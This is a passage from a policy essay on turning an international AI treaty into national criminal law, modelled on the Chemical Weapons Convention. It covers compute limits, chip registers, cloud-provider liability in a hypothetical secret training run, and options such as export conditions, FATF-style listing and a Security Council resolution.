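| Reach abroad | Article VII of the Convention | Citizens and home-registered companies, wherever the chips are |
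| Confidentiality | The 1998 US Act | A secrecy offence for officials, with limits on sending code abroad |
| Penalties | Section 229A and the 1998 Act | Prison, forfeiture of chips, and fines based on the value of the run |
| National authority | Article VII of the Convention | One office for chips, training and research |

The main offence works like a list and applies whatever the model's purpose. The draft also states that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That may be a useful shortcut between governments, but many criminal courts would reject an automatic assumption about the defendant's intent, and the offence does not need one.

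A parliament that copies the word "knowingly" from section 229 must decide what the developer has to know. If the offence requires knowing that a run has passed the limit, a developer could escape liability by not counting. The statute should therefore require developers to keep a running total, and make it an offence to exceed the limit recklessly as well as knowingly.

The law should also add up all the training that one model receives. The American chemical rules leave a gap because they count each activity separately. An AI developer could try to exploit a similar gap by retraining an existing model many times, keeping each run just below 10²³ FLOP. The draft does not specify whether these runs count together.

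Under the Convention, a waterworks can hold chlorine without anyone's approval because its purpose is permitted, but under the AI draft a good purpose is not enough. The agency may exempt work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but a company that trains a very large medical model without an exemption has no defence. Courts therefore don't have to judge developers' motives, though honest developers have to wait for an official decision.

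Owners would register the location, number, type and serial numbers of their chips, and how the chips are connected. They would also have to report any plan to move chips early enough for the government to give the agency 14 days' notice. Groups of 16 or fewer H100s stay off the register, so someone could buy several small lots and combine them. The draft asks states only to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for this. A national law could make dealers report every sale, much as British firms report even small amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.

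Inspections of declared data centres would be continuous, using methods such as resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, so asking the owner for consent each time, as BIS does at chemical plants, would make no sense. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and that slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. An AI statute could likewise make access a condition of the licence.

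An undeclared site has no licence, so officials would still need a warrant. The draft gives a state 24 hours to let inspectors in for a challenge inspection. During that time, officials from another member state may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Many constitutions would not let foreign officials search people on their own authority, so the statute should have local police do the searching while the foreign officials watch.

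The confidentiality clause needs to be stricter than the 1998 Act's, which lets American officials send a firm's declarations to the OPCW. An AI developer has to submit its training code and data, which are worth far more to a competitor than a chemical firm's declared tonnage of thiodiglycol. If the agency received copies, it would have to share them with the United States and China. The draft allows inspectors to review code and data at the training site, and a careful parliament would insist on review there.

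The fines in the 1998 Act would be far too small, since the original $25,000 a day for obstruction is less than the price of a single H100 on the draft's figures. A fine should at least exceed what the developer could gain from the run, and forfeiture of the chips would probably deter a company more than either fine. For individuals, the commentary in *If Anyone Builds It* suggests a possible template in a 1946 American law that allowed the death penalty for sharing atomic secrets with treasonous intent. The November version cites the same law but mentions only its fines and imprisonment. Prison terms like those for serious export offences would be easier to defend than the death penalty, and other countries would be more willing to extradite suspects.

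The national authority also needs a wider job than the drafts give it, one that includes keeping the chip register. In both MIRI versions, the domestic agency keeps in touch with researchers, punishes restricted research and contains accidental discoveries. If a different ministry kept the register, both offices might miss that a researcher known to one had leased a cluster known only to the other.

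The statute would need two provisions that the OPCW does not check for. The first is whistleblower protection, which both Miotti and Scher et al. call for. The November draft would void any contract that stops an employee from reporting a violation. The second is an outright ban on some research, which the draft would also oblige states to adopt. In the United States, this could conflict with the right to free speech. The government dropped a 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government could keep such privately produced information secret. A legislature could reduce the difficulty by punishing researchers only if they continue after the national authority has told them in writing that their project is banned.

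### A cloud customer trains in secret

The hardest cases may involve companies that rent out their chips. Suppose the developer Marrowby rents 1,000 H100s from Tarnfield, a cloud firm that has declared its data centre. Marrowby says it will use the chips to run an existing model for its customers, which the law allows. On 1 June it starts training a new model instead, without telling anyone.

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run passes 10²² FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁴ FLOP late on 12 June. On 5 June, one of Tarnfield's engineers notices unusually heavy traffic between the chips. This suggests training, which normally needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so she warns her manager. He asks Marrowby, which admits what it is doing and how large the run will be. The manager lets the run continue because he does not want to lose a large customer. The on-site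 inspectors discover it on 15 June, when it has used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the national authority stops it.

| Who | Offence under the model statute | From |
|---|---|---|
| Marrowby and the executive who ordered the run | Training without approval | 1 June |
| The same | Exceeding the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | 12 June |
| Tarnfield | Failing to report a suspected violation | 5 June |
| Tarnfield and its manager | Knowingly assisting Marrowby | 5 June |
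| Tarnfield's engineer | None | |

By 8 June, the run had used only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the inspectors had found it then, prosecutors could still have charged Marrowby with attempting to exceed the limit, using its plans as evidence, and Tarnfield's manager with helping. An offence that covered only completed runs would have forced them to wait or settle for the lesser charge.

The state has duties too, though its own courts would not try it for neglecting them. Under the November draft, once the state learns of the run, it must halt it and report it to the agency. If the state had never passed a law against such runs, Marrowby might escape punishment while the state answered to the treaty's other members.

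It is less clear what liability Tarnfield should face if nobody there had noticed the traffic. The law could make cloud firms liable for any illegal run on their chips. They are easier to find than their customers and can see how the hardware behaves, and the threat of prosecution would make them look for illegal runs. But an honest firm could then be prosecuted because a customer disguised its work well. Firms might also protect themselves by closely monitoring every customer's data, including that of hospitals and newspapers.

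The end-use certificate for Schedule 3 exports suggests a compromise, because exporting without one is a breach whatever the exporter knew. An AI law could likewise require Tarnfield to obtain a signed statement of intended use from anyone renting more than 16 H100s, send a copy to the national authority and keep basic records of power use and network traffic. Tarnfield would commit an offence if it skipped any of these steps, whatever it knew, but not if it took them all and Marrowby lied convincingly.

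If Marrowby split its run between Tarnfield and another cloud firm, neither firm would see the whole run. Copies of these statements would also show the national authority that Marrowby had rented from both.

The case is harder to prosecute if it crosses borders. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee, in a second country, operates chips in a third. The country with the chips can prosecute because the run took place there. The company's home state can prosecute only if its law covers what companies do abroad, which is why the model statute goes further than the Convention. If none of the three countries has a suitable law, none can prosecute.

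### A licence for one developer

Wasil and colleagues note that several scholars have suggested moving certain kinds of advanced AI development into one joint international project. Miotti's treaty comes close to this, since its agency would research very powerful systems while everyone else obeyed the ban. MIRI's draft could also lead to such a project, because it lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. To implement a treaty that set up a joint project, each country would have to ban frontier training by everyone except the project.

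The Convention's closest precedent is its treatment of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. Its verification annex allows a state to make them for a few purposes, mainly at a "single small-scale facility" that the state has approved. Other sites may make smaller amounts, and no state may hold more than one tonne in total for these purposes. OPCW inspectors visit the declared facilities. Members may transfer the chemicals only to other members and must give notice first.

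A statute for an exclusive AI project could copy much of this. It would start with a complete ban, then exempt named sites for particular work. The project would have to announce a new data centre well before using it and account for its computation, as a Schedule 1 facility accounts for its chemicals. Nobody could transfer the resulting model outside the project without permission. It would be an offence for anyone else to knowingly possess a copy, as it is in Britain to hold a Schedule 1 chemical without the required licence.

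The exemption should apply only to approved training runs, not to the whole project. Scientists at the AI project could carry out runs its supervisors had approved, but would have no protection if they secretly started another. The American exemption for officials who hold old chemical weapons is similarly narrow, since it does not let them develop new ones.

The Convention, however, lets each member have its own Schedule 1 facility and did not require Britain and the United States to hand theirs over to the OPCW, so it is not a precedent for allowing only one AI project. A state that accepted a single project would have to forbid its own companies and scientists to do work that it allowed a foreign or international body to do. Its parliament would reasonably ask how many votes the state had in running the project, since under a council of two it might have none.

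The size of the exemption also differs. The Convention keeps permitted stocks of Schedule 1 chemicals small, which limits the harm if a licensed facility misuses them. The AI project would be allowed to do the largest and most dangerous training runs in the world, so a cap on quantity could not provide the same protection. Its supervisors would have to judge whether each run was safe, which is much harder than measuring a chemical stockpile.

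Those supervisors should also be independent of the project, as in the chemical weapons model, where the OPCW inspects Schedule 1 facilities but does not run them. Under Miotti's treaty, one agency would both enforce the ban and carry out the research, and it could lift the ban once it decided it could build such systems safely. That would give the agency an interest in approving its own work.

Criminal law may be hard to apply inside the project because staff of international organisations often have immunity from national courts for their official work. If a project scientist deliberately exceeded an approved limit, the host country might be unable to charge her even if its law made this a crime. The treaty would need to require the project to waive immunity in such cases, and the host country's statute would need to cover project staff of any nationality.

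A treaty could instead allow each member one licensed AI facility, with a common limit and international inspections. That would be much closer to the Schedule 1 rules, and governments might find it easier to accept. But it would permit several frontier projects at once, so countries could continue the race that a single project is supposed to prevent.

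## Where does the chemical weapons comparison fail for AI, and what could close the gaps?

A statute against oversized training runs would bind Marrowby only in countries whose parliaments had passed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lasted since 1997 although a third of its members lack some of the required laws, and an AI treaty would probably have gaps too. Those gaps could matter less than they do for chemicals, because few countries make or hold large numbers of AI chips, but they could also matter more, because one country without a law might be enough for someone to build what the treaty forbids.

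### How many countries need a law?

Many countries can supply a chemical weapons programme. Iraq's had 207 suppliers from 21 states. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, places the critical companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and notes that many steps in making the chips depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporting states jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

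Scher (2025), who led the writing of MIRI's draft, estimated in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that about three factories make the part of AI chips that does the computing. He called the figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, inspectors there could record every new AI chip as it left. It would then matter little if Kiribati had no AI law, because it has no large data centre in which someone could break the ban.

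But chips can be moved abroad and used remotely. Suppose Marrowby ships 1,000 H100s to a country with no AI law. At the prices in MIRI's draft, they would cost about $31 million, and they could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just under twelve days. Scher says one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so the cluster would use about as much as 1,000 homes. He expects governments to find the biggest data centres easily but thinks smaller ones are much harder to detect.

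Marrowby could also stay at home and rent the chips over the internet. The US government treats this as a gap in its export controls. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

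Belfield expects chip-making states to refuse to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. They probably would refuse a country that advertised its lax rules. They are less likely to notice a country that has a few ordinary data centres and hasn't yet passed its implementing bill, and that country would already have the chips when someone misused them.

An AI treaty needs few national laws, but it will need more as chips spread. An overall count of countries with implementing laws, like the OPCW's, would be a poor guide. It would be more useful to count the chips in countries that could not prosecute anyone for misusing them.

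### Is there time to pass the laws?

The number of states that the OPCW counts as having complete laws rises by about two a year. Nuclear controls also developed slowly. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957, but governments agreed on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. He expects that institutions for AI may take years or decades to build.

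He also suggests that delay might do less damage because AI chips improve so fast. Developers have to keep buying new ones to compete, and stockpiled chips soon become outdated. Exporters could therefore put pressure on a state that never legislated by withholding new chips, since its developers would soon fall behind.

This argument works for a race to build the most capable models, but it works badly for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because the leading companies already train with far more compute than that. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times MIRI's limit. Marrowby could break that limit with old H100s for many years, and better algorithms would let it get more from each chip. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to train well across scattered sites.

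### What if someone copies the model?

A militia that wants more nerve agent has to buy more ingredients and make another batch, but someone who steals a model's weights can copy them almost for free, and the copy works as well as the original. Inspectors can watch a furnace destroy a shell, but they cannot be sure that a developer who deletes the weights has not kept a copy.

Security at AI companies was worrying when Belfield wrote. In 2024 none of them met the third of five levels that RAND, an American research organisation, had defined for protecting model weights. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing them, but it would not keep out the best state hackers. Some companies may have improved since.

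Training a model is much harder than copying one. Every training run needs chips, power and time, and a thief who wants to run a large model for millions of users also needs many chips. A ban on training can work for future models, even if it does nothing about those already on people's computers, so passing laws early matters more for AI than for chemicals. A state that bans a nerve agent late can still seize what people made before the ban, but it may never recover a model that somebody has put online.

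### How bad is one failure?

The 1988 chemical attack on the Iraqi town of Halabja was a terrible crime that killed thousands of people, but the damage had a limit, and the Convention has survived later attacks in Syria and Salisbury. Scher thinks an AI treaty could not survive its worst failure, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If he is right, one country's bad law could make the whole treaty fail, even if the other 192 countries had good ones.

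Others share some of that fear. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. But no such disaster has happened, and its likelihood is very uncertain.

A breach of the training limit would also not usually be a disaster. Dozens of existing models exceed the limit and have not caused one. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins, which gives the treaty a margin for error. The treaty could probably tolerate a few illegal runs just above the limit if inspectors found them soon, but not a country where runs kept growing for years and nobody had the power to stop them.

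### Do governments want it for themselves?

By 1993 most governments had decided they could do without chemical weapons, but few have decided that about advanced AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and would stay ahead. He said AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

AI's commercial value adds to its attraction. Scher compares AI with CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to phase out. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time of that agreement, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a company's share value against a year's sales. Still, a legislature that restricted AI would be taking on a far richer industry than the makers of CFCs or mustard gas.

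Scher replies that superintelligence, unlike nerve gas, would be useless as a weapon, because a government that built an AI it could not control would be among the victims. If leaders believed this, they would have a better reason to obey an AI treaty than they ever had to give up chemical weapons. But most now see AI as a valuable technology with some risks, and the advantages of being slightly ahead are much easier to see than the danger.

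Governments agree more readily about keeping AI from others than about restricting themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states can cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors, as they did with nuclear material. Resolution 1540 rests on the same common interest. The chemical weapons approach is therefore more promising against a private group secretly training a model than against a government that wants the model itself. The remedies for missing laws don't fix that weakness, but they can make it harder for a private developer to find a country where its training run is legal.

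### Would model laws be enough?

The easiest remedy is to give every parliament a draft law to adopt, but this has not been enough for chemical weapons. States have had such drafts since 1996, yet 63 States Parties still had incomplete laws in 2025, largely because a good draft does not get a bill onto parliament's agenda.

An AI treaty could use the same help more efficiently by concentrating it on countries that have or plan to build large data centres. It could also require every state to pass its law before joining, as Britain did for chemical weapons, and admit the state only once the treaty's agency had found that law complete. Fewer states would join at first, but every member could prosecute violations from the day it joined.

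This works only if states want to join. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW supports its members' peaceful chemistry and that the IAEA helps with nuclear energy, and they suggest sharing safe uses of AI in the same way. For most countries, though, access to the chips would probably be a stronger incentive.

### What trade limits on outsiders achieved

The Convention already uses trade to attract members. Its ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members took effect only in April 2000, which gave states three years to join before they lost their suppliers. After five years, members were supposed to consider stricter rules for Schedule 3 exports than the end-use certificate, but they never agreed on a complete ban, probably because so much ordinary industry uses the chemicals.

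Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members still outside the Convention. Trade was one of several reasons that states joined. American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing exports. But a North Korean government that wants nerve agents is unlikely to give them up to buy ingredients for ink.

The Convention's trade rules depend on whether the buyer's country has joined, not on whether it has passed an implementing law, and an AI treaty should avoid this weakness. The 27 States Parties with no reported law can buy Schedule 2 chemicals under the Convention just as Germany can. The rules gave them a reason to join but no further reason to legislate. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would also deny outsiders access that members receive, but it would not require members to report their laws, so a country could join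 and get the access without passing one.

### Chips in exchange for a law

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would avoid that mistake by making a country's access to chips depend on its rules. Each government would regulate large training runs at home. A new International AI Agency would set standards for these regulations and check whether each country met them. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that improved its rules could regain access. Belfield takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards.

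Members would track chips by giving each one an identity number and recording every change of owner. Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded owner would be held responsible, so dealers would have a reason to check their customers. Auditors could visit randomly selected sites. The rules would exempt phones, cars and nearly all other electronics, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is the most advanced kind.

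This would be a much stronger incentive than anything in the Convention. A finance minister who wants a data centre may well persuade parliament to make time for the bill. It would also reward the right thing, provided that the agency checked enforcement as well as legislation. Belgium already had a complete chemical weapons law and a sanctions rule when the isopropanol was shipped to Syria, so checking its legislation alone would not have revealed the problem.

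Buyers may smuggle chips or learn to do without them. Countries that import many advanced chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, may resent having to ask permission. Some will call the agreement unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, because it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, made a related complaint to the Security Council, saying the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest (*OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026).

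China is the largest difficulty. Belfield thought in 2024 that the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply, though it was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but even if China succeeded slowly, countries without an AI law would have another supplier. The condition would work far better if China joined and applied it to its own exports.

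Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Limiting the exceptions to four was a considerable achievement for nuclear weapons, but four exceptions to an AI treaty would be far too many if one unsafe superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The agreement would need two additions to deal with renting and technical change. A country should get chips only if its law makes cloud companies identify foreign customers and report large computing jobs. Otherwise, Marrowby could rent chips in a compliant country. Members should also be able to update the list of controlled chips without unanimous agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that critics accuse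 Russia of blocking updates to its lists.

### Naming the weakest states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of about forty members that sets standards against money laundering, has shown that publicly listing countries can lead them to change their laws. Its assessors, who come from other governments, examine whether a country has the right laws and how well they work. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks other countries to take precautions or impose restrictions. Banks read both lists, and many take longer to serve customers in the listed countries and charge them more.

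In 2000 and 2001 the FATF listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and all of them had done enough to get off the list by 2006. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to leave it. The United Arab Emirates, one of the chip importers that Belfield mentions, was on it from 2022 to 2024. The OPCW also publishes a table showing which states lack an implementing law, but no bank or chemical supplier treats a country differently because of it.

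The FATF's method would also rely less than the OPCW's on what governments admit, because FATF assessors visit countries and read their case files.

The lists have drawbacks. Some governments pass laws to satisfy assessors and then hardly use them. Myanmar came off the old list in 2006 but has been on the black list since 2022. Ordinary people suffer when banks become wary of listed countries, and powerful members seldom appear on a list that they help to write. An AI list would have to cover the United States and China, where a failure would matter most, and neither would want to be listed.

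The list would also need chip makers, cloud companies and the lenders who finance data centres to do what banks do. They could, since none of them would want to spend a billion dollars on a building whose chips might never arrive. A country with no plans to build data centres would ignore the list, but it would therefore also have little that anyone could misuse.

### Could the Security Council order it?

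A Chapter VII resolution on AI could bind every UN member at once, as Resolution 1540 did, but no government appears to have proposed a draft as of late November 2026. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists meetings under the Council in December 2024 and April 2025, with no vote at either. On 31 December 2025, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and security that took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, attributes the statement's careful wording to disagreement among states over whether the Council should have any role.

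The Security Council must find a threat to the peace before it can use Chapter VII, and France came closest to making that case for AI. It chaired the Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

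At the same meeting, Amodei called for "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already requires states to ban private groups from developing those weapons, whatever tools they use. A new resolution would add something only if it placed duties on AI companies, such as testing whether their models can help someone make these weapons and reporting the results.

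A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. Each of the five permanent members has a different idea of what should happen, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) and, for Russia, CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) report:

| Permanent member | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposes a global regulator; wants governments to build their own expertise and share good practice |
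| China | Wants stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders |
| France | Wants an international framework to regulate AI |
| Britain | Says that protecting the public cannot be left to companies; plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Russia | Wants wider access for developing countries and no monopoly for a few companies and states |

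The United States objects most firmly. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later he warned the Council that dialogue must not drift in that direction. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, linked such opposition to some large powers' wish to keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

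A copy of Resolution 1540 for AI would arguably not be global governance in Kratsios's sense. Each government would write and enforce its own law, which is close to what he recommends, and there would be no world regulator or inspectors. But the resolution would oblige Congress to pass an AI law, and Trump has told the General Assembly that he will encourage AI, "not rein it in".

The other permanent members of the Security Council could accept an AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 fairly easily, because it would leave them free to continue their own projects. Resolution 1540 covers only those acting without a state's lawful authority. If an AI resolution did the same, a government could authorise its own companies to train whatever they wanted and still comply. The resolution would stop secret developers but not the race between governments. To support a single international project,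 the Council would have to forbid states to authorise any other, and the permanent members would have to give up their own. Resolution 1540 did not require them to give up their nuclear weapons when they adopted it in 2004.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 would also have weak supervision. The 1540 Committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. India might also object again to the Council making law for all countries, though it shares part of the aim. In November 2026 its ambassador told the Council that misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors was "a matter of grave concern", and warned against deepening inequality between countries (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)).

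The wider UN is no closer to agreement. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI without a vote, but in November 2026 one of its committees approved a Russian draft on civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* gives 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. If states are this divided over a non-binding text, a binding order seems unlikely soon.

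Permanent members also use the veto regularly. In October 2026 Russia blocked an American draft on Western Sahara, an issue the Council had long treated as routine (Arab News' *Russia vetos US-drafted resolution on Western Sahara*). A serious AI attack could still change minds quickly. The Council passed Resolution 1373 on terrorism seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments that want an AI resolution would be wise to prepare a careful draft in advance, because one written that quickly would probably be bad.

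### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said in November that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

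According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries.

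None of this limits a training run or requires either country to pass a law, but it helps a future treaty by giving the two governments somewhere to discuss a text. Resolution 1540 began as a private draft between the United States and Britain, and an AI resolution would almost certainly have to begin between the United States and China.

Even the warning channel would work better with some implementing legislation. A government can pass on only the incidents it hears about. If Marrowby's software broke into a Chinese hospital and the company kept quiet, the White House would have no warning to send. Without waiting for a treaty, each country could pass a short law requiring developers to report serious incidents within a day or two.

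The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026 does not create that duty. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, so a prosecutor could not charge a company merely for breaking it, and it does not cover companies that did not sign. It may still help the drafters of a later statute. If the auditors do their work properly, Congress will have some evidence of which checks are practical and what they cost. It had no such evidence for chemical plants in 1998, when industry reporting was already late.
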